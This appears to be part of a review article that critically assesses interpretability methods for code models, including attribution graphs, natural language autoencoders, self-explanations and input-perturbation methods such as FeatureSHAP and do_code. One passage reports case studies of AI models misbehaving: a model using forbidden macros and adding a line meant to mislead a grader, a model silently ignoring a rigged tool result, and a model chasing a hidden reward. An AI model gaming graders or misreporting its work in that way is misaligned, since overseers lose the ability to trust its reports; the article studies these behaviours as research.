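An attribution graph also traces a computation through components, but it works on an ordinary dense model and describes a single prompt. Gao and colleagues' circuits are meant to hold for every input of a task, which Leo Gao's announcement lists as an advantage. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits because the method for selecting their nodes does not directly optimise task performance, but did not test this.

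*CodeCircuit* builds a graph for each line that Gemma 2 2B writes:

1. Run the model and record its hidden states.
2. Replace each feed-forward part with a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the feed-forward part's output instead of rebuilding its input.
3. Add an error node for whatever the transcoder misses, so that the model's output stays the same.
4. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their recorded values. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is then a simple multiplication.
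5. Calculate these effects and keep the nodes that influence the output most.

The strength of the connection from feature i to a later feature j is

w(i, j) = a(i) · (r(j) · J · d(i))

Here a(i) is the activation of feature i, d(i) is the direction it writes to, r(j) is the direction that feature j reads from, and J describes how the layers in between change the signal. If a(i) is 2, d(i) is (0.6, 0.8), r(j) is (1, 0) and the signal passes through unchanged, the strength is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

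The graphs differ in size, so *CodeCircuit* summarises each one as a fixed-length list of numbers. These include the number of active features, the influence of the error nodes, the density of connections and the length of the shortest path from input to output. A classifier made of many decision trees then predicts whether the line is correct.

### Results against baselines

The baselines use the model's confidence in its tokens or how its hidden states change from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

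| Test language | Best baseline | CodeCircuit, trained on the same language | CodeCircuit, trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 |

The graphs clearly contain information about the labels. However, *CodeCircuit* learned from labelled lines, while the baselines are fixed scores that involve no training. A probe trained on the hidden states with the same labels would show whether the graphs add any information. The method is also far from usable for detecting faulty lines, since catching 95% of them would mean flagging 78 to 81% of the correct ones.

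The paper describes the transfer between languages as robust, but it compares those results only with the probability of the most likely token. The gain over the best baseline is small for Python and Java and absent for C++. This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that errors have the same internal structure in every language.

The classifier could also be relying partly on a line's position. GPT-4o was told to label every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. If line 4 of a ten-line program contains a mistake, lines 5 to 10 also count as wrong, even a harmless `return low`. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, and their graphs probably contain more active features because more text precedes them.

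This might also explain why AUROC in Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. The paper attributes the rise to richer activations in longer programs. A classifier trained only on the line number would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a predictive graph may still be unfaithful

Even with perfect labels, predicting correctness from the graph would not show that the graph describes the model's computation. A classifier that relied only on the number of nodes and their activations would do just as well if the connections in every graph were rewired at random, which would make them meaningless. A faithful graph might also fail to predict correctness, if the model computes right and wrong lines in similar ways.

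Matching the model's output is not evidence of faithfulness either, because the error nodes guarantee a match on the original prompt. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so for the closing quotation mark, it could show information about the quote type moving to the last token, but not why the attention head attended to the opening quote.

A direct test would change features in the model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. *CodeCircuit* describes one intervention in detail. Gemma had written a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. It used `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, so the program could run forever. The researchers traced the mistake to a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

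This shows that the feature can affect the line, but not that the label is right or that the graph is faithful. The correct line is a common pattern in binary search, so other disturbances might have produced it too. The paper mentions other errors corrected by strengthening features, but doesn't report a success rate, results for random features, or how many correct programs the same changes would break.

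## Written explanations produced from hidden states

A feature doesn't explain anything until someone names it, for example "greedy matching", and the name may be wrong. Some researchers therefore train models to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but a reader still has to know whether a sentence describes the code or the model being explained.

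### Explaining code and explaining a model

A sentence offered as the reason for a warning may be true of the program, true of the model's computation, or convincing, and none of these guarantees the others. Take the detector that flags `mean` because of the variable name `total`:

| Explanation of the warning | True of the program? | The detector's reason? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The function divides by zero if the list is empty." | Yes | No | Yes |
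| "The function has a variable called `total`." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The loop skips the last item." | No | No | To a hurried reader |

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these properties in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. In their system, VulnLens, GPT-5.4 describes a C or C++ function from seven angles, such as data flow and memory access. GPT-5.4 is not told whether the function is vulnerable, and its instructions forbid it from judging that. A separately trained detector then uses the code and the descriptions to classify the function. For one function in QEMU, a program that emulates computers, GPT-5.4 wrote that no visible check limits an index before the function uses it to read from a table. The official patch limits that index.

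Two reviewers examined 210 of GPT-5.4's descriptions, covering 30 functions. One rated 205 fully correct (97.6%), and the other rated 209 fully correct (99.5%). The reviewers were judging whether the descriptions were correct about the code. GPT-5.4 writes the descriptions before the detector produces a verdict, so they cannot explain how the detector reached it.

The detector uses the content of the descriptions. When Trad and colleagues trained it with descriptions shuffled between functions, its F1 score fell from 77.2% to 66.8%. But it performs nearly as well when some descriptions are partly wrong. F1 was 76.4% with descriptions from a smaller model, of which the reviewers rated only 58% and 66% fully correct. The researchers suggest that a partly wrong description can still mention the relevant operations.

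GPT-5.4's descriptions did not improve its own verdicts either. It recognised 45.5% of the vulnerable functions from the code alone and 39.8% when the prompt also included its seven descriptions. Evidently, a model can describe a function correctly and then give a verdict that the description doesn't explain.

### Rationales tied to hidden states

*Decodable but Not Faithful* tried to tie a model's written rationale to facts that a program can check. In the code experiment, a small language model receives a function, writes an explanation, and then states 12 claims in a fixed format, such as the function's time complexity and whether it changes its input. Software supplies the right answers. During training, a linear classifier predicts these answers from the average hidden state over the tokens of the explanation. This is a probe, except that the model's own weights also change to make the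 probe succeed. Training minimises

loss = L_text + λ₁ · L_claim + λ₂ · L_probe

where L_text is the error in predicting the next token, L_claim is the error in the stated claims, L_probe is the classifier's error, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. The classifier's average accuracy over the 12 claims is called coupling. It was 0.986 with the last term and 0.286 without it.

The researchers then read 20 of the explanations and found none that described the code's behaviour correctly. An unusual tokeniser had garbled the text, so they repeated the experiment with a standard one. The new explanations were fluent but described other algorithms. For selection sort, the model's fixed claims correctly gave a running time proportional to n² for a list of n items, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a time proportional to n. Another explanation described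 a Caesar cipher as a search for palindromes. About 18% of the explanations gave the right time complexity, fewer than expected from guessing among three answers.

A token's hidden state contains more than the token, so coupling can be high even when the explanation is bad. While the model writes "the sum of a list", attention lets each of these tokens draw on the selection sort earlier in the text. Their hidden states can therefore contain "n²" even though the words are about something else. L_probe rewards this but does not directly influence which words the model picks. Neither raising λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 nor starting from a pretrained model improved the text.

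The training data paired functions with explanations of other functions, so the model learned to write about the wrong algorithm. The experiment is therefore no evidence that language models usually explain code this badly. But it does show that a probe can find the right answer in a model's hidden states even when the model's explanation is wrong, so a successful probe is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

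### Turning a hidden state into text and back

A natural language autoencoder puts the training pressure on the words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a short text in place of the list of active features:

1. Record the hidden state h of one token at a chosen layer.
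2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the model that takes h in place of a word's embedding and writes a text about it.
3. Give only the text to the reconstructor, a shortened copy of the model, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward the closer its text brings ĥ to h. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on the language model Claude's summaries of the passage before the token. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. For three Claude models, the finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

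Two of the case studies involve programming. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account.

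In the second case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script although its instructions forbade macros, and it added the line `No_macro_used=True`. The texts described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. In a follow-up toy task with a different model, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt promised a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's texts, rebuilt the hidden state from both the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did.

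Models trained to conceal a secret word allow a more direct check. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described in words how the hidden states of each such model differed from those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. Written explanations can therefore contain real information about a hidden state.

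The explanations also contain many false statements, some of them about the input itself. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and not to rely on single claims.

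### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the right hidden state. In their example, a text describes a hidden state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, so the claim about what the state does could be missing or false without lowering the reconstruction score.

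Three texts about the division sign in `mean` show the same problem:

- "A division at the end of an averaging function. `len` comes next."
- "A division at the end of an averaging function. `len` comes next. The model assumes that the list has items."
- "A division at the end of an averaging function. `len` comes next. The model has noticed that the list may be empty."

If the shared sentences are enough to rebuild the state, all three texts get the same score, although the last two contradict each other. If an added sentence does change the reconstruction, the score improves when ĥ moves closer to h, whether or not the sentence is true. To find out which sentence is true, one has to change the state and check whether the model's output changes as the sentence implies.

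Šekrst and Geld also describe a private-code problem. The verbaliser and the reconstructor learn together, so words could take on meanings that only the reconstructor can decode. For example, "harbour" might come to stand for division by zero. Reconstruction could then be excellent even though the text was useless to a person. Something similar happened in early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where some runs without the initial summaries produced garbled text while reconstruction improved.

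The finished autoencoders showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be unlikely if the information lay in the exact choice of words. But a code made of false statements, with a typical error for each kind of passage, could survive all of these changes, because a false statement is still false after it is paraphrased.

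*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged the autoencoders' claims about the input.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

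The difference in reconstruction was probably small partly because even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last word, reached 0.67. The rest of the text therefore adds little to the score and can be wrong without lowering it much. The model is small and old, and even the ordinary version was far less accurate than Anthropic's. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not make the claims true.

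More training does not reliably improve the explanations. In the ordinary version, reinforcement learning raised the explained variance from 0.61 to 0.70, while the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested, for instance, whether the texts reveal that a hint misled the model. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but extended training could make some of them worse. They also developed extensions that reduce false claims.

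Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Deleting true claims from a text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the passage also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which is expected if the score measures closeness to h. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a stricter standard by judging every claim separately, but it checks only whether each claim is true of the hidden state, not whether it describes the computation that follows.

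The two sides disagree less than the title of Šekrst and Geld's paper suggests. Anthropic's researchers treat the texts as hypotheses and used other methods to support their findings. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that such support is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where users need it most. They propose making the steering experiment routine. For the third text about `mean`, a researcher could change "may be empty" to "cannot be empty", steer the model with the difference, and see whether it stops writing code that handles empty lists. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because the model might respond to the added direction as it would to a new instruction. The experiment with odd and even numbers is open to the same doubt.

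### Models' own explanations

A model can also explain itself in its ordinary output, without a second model to interpret its hidden states. The best evidence for such explanations is a prediction test by Mayne and colleagues, in which predictor models made 11% to 37% fewer errors when given the explanations.

Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictors, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

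| Model family | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every model family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations by other models achieved 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain probably came from reasoning about the question that any capable model could do.

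None of the seven datasets contained code. The average gain varied too widely to suggest a figure for code, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

The same test could work for vulnerability verdicts, with the versions of a function before and after a fix as the two inputs. It would need many pairs because models mostly give both versions the same verdict, as Wiryadi found. A predictor could usually be right without an explanation by guessing that the verdict stays the same, so an explanation would have few errors left to remove and the measured gain would be very noisy. The test is even harder to apply to generated programs, which have no yes-or-no answer to predict, and Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem.

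## Explanations made without access to internal features

A developer who uses a closed commercial model can't read its hidden states, but can change the input and compare the outputs. Some services also return the probability of each token. Several methods explain code models from this information alone, so comparing them with the methods covered so far shows what reading the internals adds.

### Deleting and editing code

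Two early methods explain one prediction at a time. SIVAND reduces a program to a fragment that still gets the same prediction. For the detector that relied on the name `total`, it might shrink `mean` to `total = 0`. Cito and colleagues (2022) looked for counterfactual edits, which are small changes to the code that reverse the prediction. Renaming `total` to `s` would reverse the same detector's prediction.

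Both methods establish facts about the model's behaviour. If the new name changes the verdict, the verdict depended on the name. But the remaining fragment may be unlike any code in the training data, and the result shows only how the detector treats one function, not how it treats bugs in general.

### Separating correlation from cause with do_code

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, developed do_code to answer broader questions, such as whether a model predicts tokens less well in buggy code. The treatment is the difference between two sets of inputs, in this example buggy and fixed methods. The outcome is based on the model's token probabilities and is usually cross-entropy, an error measure that rises when the model gives the actual tokens a low probability.

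Simply comparing the two sets can mislead because of confounders, properties that influence both the treatment and the outcome. For example, long methods contain more bugs. If they are also harder to predict, the model will do worse on buggy code even if the bugs themselves have no effect. The following numbers are invented and assume equal numbers of buggy and fixed methods.

| Length of method | Share of buggy methods | Share of fixed methods | Error on buggy | Error on fixed |
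|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 80% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Long | 80% | 20% | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The average error is 0.2 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 5.1 = 4.5 on buggy code and 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 2.6 on fixed code, a difference of 1.9. Among methods of the same length, the difference is 0.1. do_code removes the influence of length by giving both groups the same mix of lengths. Half of all methods are short, so the averages become 3.6 and 3.5, and the estimated effect of the bugs is 0.1.

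In general, the simple comparison uses

p(Y | T = t) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z | t)

and the adjustment formula replaces this with

p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) · p(z)

Here Y is the outcome, T is the treatment and z runs over the values of the confounder. do(T = t) means setting the treatment to t instead of only observing it. The formulas differ in the last factor, which is the mix of lengths within one group in the first and over all methods in the second. The difference between the adjusted averages is called the average treatment effect.

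The adjustment works only for confounders the researcher has thought of and measured. Palacio and colleagues started from a list that included lines of code and the numbers of loops, returns and variables.

### What the case study of ten models found

Palacio and colleagues studied six recurrent networks, three versions of GPT-2 and CodeBERT in seven scenarios, most of which covered only some of the models. They tested the effect of bugs on three models, using 64,722 Java methods. For the smallest GPT-2, the distributions of cross-entropy for buggy and fixed code were 0.67 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), but the average treatment effect was only −0.0002. The researchers concluded that bugs do not affect the model's predictions and that the apparent link is due to confounding, probably by the number of tokens in a method.

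The first conclusion may well be right, but their own data count against the second. Token count correlated strongly with cross-entropy (0.88), but a confounder must also differ between the two groups, and the distance between the groups' token counts was just 0.06. Other properties of the code differed just as little. If the two groups have nearly the same mix of lengths, both formulas give nearly the same answer, so the adjustment cannot have removed a large difference.

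More likely, the difference was tiny from the start. The distance of 0.67 has no units, whereas the average treatment effect is in the same units as the cross-entropy. In the example that Palacio and colleagues plot, they calculated the distance from resampled data. If they resampled averages, these would vary very little because there are so many methods, and even a trivial difference could separate them. The outcome also covers every token in a method, so an effect on the few tokens after a bug would be diluted.

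To check their estimates, Palacio and colleagues added a random confounder, simulated an unobserved one, dropped part of the data, and replaced the treatment with a random placebo. The first three changes should leave the estimate roughly the same, and the placebo should bring it to zero. The estimates for bugs passed, but any estimate that is already almost zero will pass the placebo test.

In another scenario, the researchers compared pairs of code methods that differed only in details such as names, literal values and layout. They report that the number of edits strongly affected the difference in cross-entropy, with estimates between 0.56 and 0.87 for three models. They call this result stable, although simulating an unobserved confounder roughly halved each estimate. When they instead used the token count to identify the effect, the estimate fell below 0.002.

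For GPT-2, the number of layers correlated at 0.73 with the probability given to brackets and similar tokens. Palacio and colleagues dismissed the estimated effect of 0.018 as close to zero. However, a regression normally gives the effect of one additional layer, and their GPT-2 models had between 6 and 24 layers. If 0.018 is the effect per layer, the probability would differ by about 0.32 between the smallest and largest models, which is a large difference.

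The adjustment formula is sound, but these results show that its estimates depend heavily on units and on the choice of confounders. The explanations also describe average performance on a dataset, not why a model wrote a particular line. Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that do_code can estimate whether the number of layers matters but not which layers matter, because that would require looking inside the network.

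### Shapley values for the parts of a prompt

FeatureSHAP explains a single output and does not even need token probabilities. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, divide a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each requirement. They run the model with different combinations of parts and compare each output with the original one. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average increase in similarity when a part joins the others:

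φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S ranges over all sets of parts without part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the similarity between the original output and the output for S alone. The factor in front weights every order of adding the parts equally.

Suppose a prompt for `mean` has two parts, and the similarities (again invented) are as follows:

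| Parts in the prompt | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "Write a function that averages a list." | 0.7 |
| "Return 0 for an empty list." | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the first part raises the similarity by 0.7 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Adding the second part raises it by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. A third part that never changed the output, such as "This is for a school project", would get 0.

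The similarity measure affects what these scores mean. For generated code, Vitale and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax trees and data flow without running the programs. The instruction about empty lists gets a low score because it changes only a line or two of code, but it determines whether `mean([])` crashes. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a requirement is unimportant or that the model ignored it.

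The choice of parts also matters, because equally reasonable divisions of the same input can give different scores. For code, a parser separates the function header from the statements in the body. For English prompts, a language model chooses the parts. On average, its most common division of a prompt came up in 86% of repeated runs. Its boundaries were closer to a human annotator's than were those of a program that splits at full stops.

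### Irrelevant sentences and fidelity

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant part into each prompt, such as a sentence about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. They kept only the prompts whose output stayed exactly the same, so the correct attribution for the inserted part was close to zero. A harder version of the test inserted a part from another prompt in the same dataset.

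Vitale and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano on writing and summarising code. They used TokenSHAP, an earlier method, to estimate Shapley values for single tokens, then added up the values for each part of the prompt. They also gave GPT-5-mini the prompt and the output and had it estimate how much each part mattered. The table shows the range of average scores for the inserted part, where lower is better.

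| Inserted part | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense sentence | 0.010–0.049 | 0.041–0.102 | Not tested | 0.161–0.194 |
| Part of another prompt | 0.009–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.014–0.031 | 0.146–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP clearly did better than TokenSHAP, but Vitale and colleagues selected the prompts in a way that makes the test easy. They kept a prompt only if adding the irrelevant part left the output unchanged, so when FeatureSHAP removes that part, it gets back the original prompt and the same output. At least one of its comparisons is therefore certain to show no effect. The selection also left only 54 to 395 of the 1,140 code-writing prompts, depending on the model and the type of insertion, and these were the ones on which the model was hardest to distract.

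GPT-5-mini's results are another reason for caution, because its average was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of eight comparisons even though it did not run the model with any part of the input removed. An irrelevant instruction is easy to spot by reading, so a method can score well on this test without any information about how the model behaves.

Vitale and colleagues claim that FeatureSHAP has higher fidelity than the other methods, but only this test supports the claim. They acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant parts are necessary but not sufficient for correct explanations. The test does not show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts correctly. One could check this by changing a highly ranked requirement and a low-ranked one in many prompts and comparing the effects on the generated programs.

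### The cost of an explanation

With GPT-4.1-nano, explaining a generated program took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. Explaining a summary cost less than $0.0002. These costs are low partly because Vitale and colleagues ran about seven combinations per code-writing prompt, whereas the full formula needs 128 for a prompt with seven parts.

Seven runs are about enough to leave out each part once. If FeatureSHAP mostly does this, it can miss instructions that appear twice. Suppose the description and an example both show that an empty list should give 0. Removing only one of them doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant, although the full formula would split the credit between them. Prompts often repeat information like this, and Vitale and colleagues warn that related parts, such as a function's description and its signature, can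 distort the scores.

### Patterns over thousands of predictions

CodeQ, first described in 2025, combines explanations of many single tokens into a picture of the whole model. As Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, the method starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the model's next token, until the chosen tokens are enough for the prediction. It then sorts the chosen tokens into categories such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and counts them. SIVAND also looks for a sufficient fragment, but it removes code instead of adding it.

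To reduce the problem of damaged inputs, Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on inputs with random tokens left out. CodeQ therefore explains the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, so CodeQ can't be used on closed models, even though its explanations use only token probabilities.

Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to 12,000 outputs of CodeParrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters. They concluded that the model relies much more on shallow cues, such as indentation, than on the program's logic. For one type of prompt, CodeQ selected structural tokens about 69,000 times per trial and conditionals only 328 times.

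These counts need to be compared with how often each kind of token occurs in the prompts, because common tokens have more chances to be chosen. Another of their measures suggests that, contrary to the counts, individual loop tokens may matter more than structural ones. The median probability associated with a chosen token was 0.064 for structural tokens, 0.070 for conditionals and 0.092 for loops.

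They also argue that the categories capture real patterns, because sorting tokens into them reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by about half. But merging items into groups cannot increase entropy, whatever the groups are. A comparison with random categories of the same sizes would show whether the size of the reduction depends on this particular grouping.

### What practitioners' approval shows

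Vitale and colleagues showed 37 people six FeatureSHAP explanations each, three for generated code and three for summaries. Their 2025 preprint includes one of these explanations, for a summary of a function that creates a computing instance and waits until the operation is complete. FeatureSHAP assigned 46% of the credit for the summary to the function's header and none to a line that stores the operation's name.

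The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. One participant wrote that the highlights would lead them to rewrite the prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the rest. That concern is reasonable, given what a low score can mean.

The ratings are decent evidence that people find explanations in terms of whole requirements readable and would like to use them. For the faithfulness scale, participants said whether they agreed that the most highlighted parts were also the most important ones behind the output. They had no way of knowing what the model had used, so these ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, not whether they were faithful.

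The survey also did not measure whether the highlights improved anyone's decisions. Participants rated whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject an output, but they did not have to find a faulty one. They also did not see random highlights or highlights from another method for comparison. Vitale and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic network. Of these, 26 were doctoral or master's students and only seven worked in industry.

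In Khati and colleagues' user study, which also had 37 participants, people approved of explanations that differed from their own. Participants found CodeQ informative and useful, but when they marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output, the overlap with CodeQ's choices was only 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Khati and colleagues interpret this as a gap between human and machine reasoning. The low overlap could equally come from errors in CodeQ's explanations, and neither the participants' approval nor the overlap scores can show which is the cause.

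### What reading the internals adds

Methods that work from inputs and outputs have an advantage over many methods that read hidden states. They directly measure how edits to the input change the model's output, whereas a probe may find information in the hidden states that the model never uses. FeatureSHAP also works on closed models, since it needs only their outputs.

These methods can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every input tried. For example, a model that chooses between `]` and `]]` by counting open brackets and one that does so by averaging them over the text would both close short lists correctly. FeatureSHAP or counterfactual edits on short lists would give similar explanations for both, probably pointing to the opening brackets. Long lists would reveal the difference, but a researcher would have to think of trying them. OpenAI's researchers knew that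 long lists and stray brackets in comments might cause errors because they had read the circuit that makes this choice.

Once they had this hypothesis, they could test it using only inputs and outputs. A developer who only wants to avoid the error does not need to know which components cause it, but someone who wants to repair the model or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs has more reason to examine its internals. Vitale and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by changing the internal activations linked to a highly scored part of the prompt and checking whether the output changes as expected. They have not yet done this, and they do not claim that FeatureSHAP's scores match the model's internal decision process.
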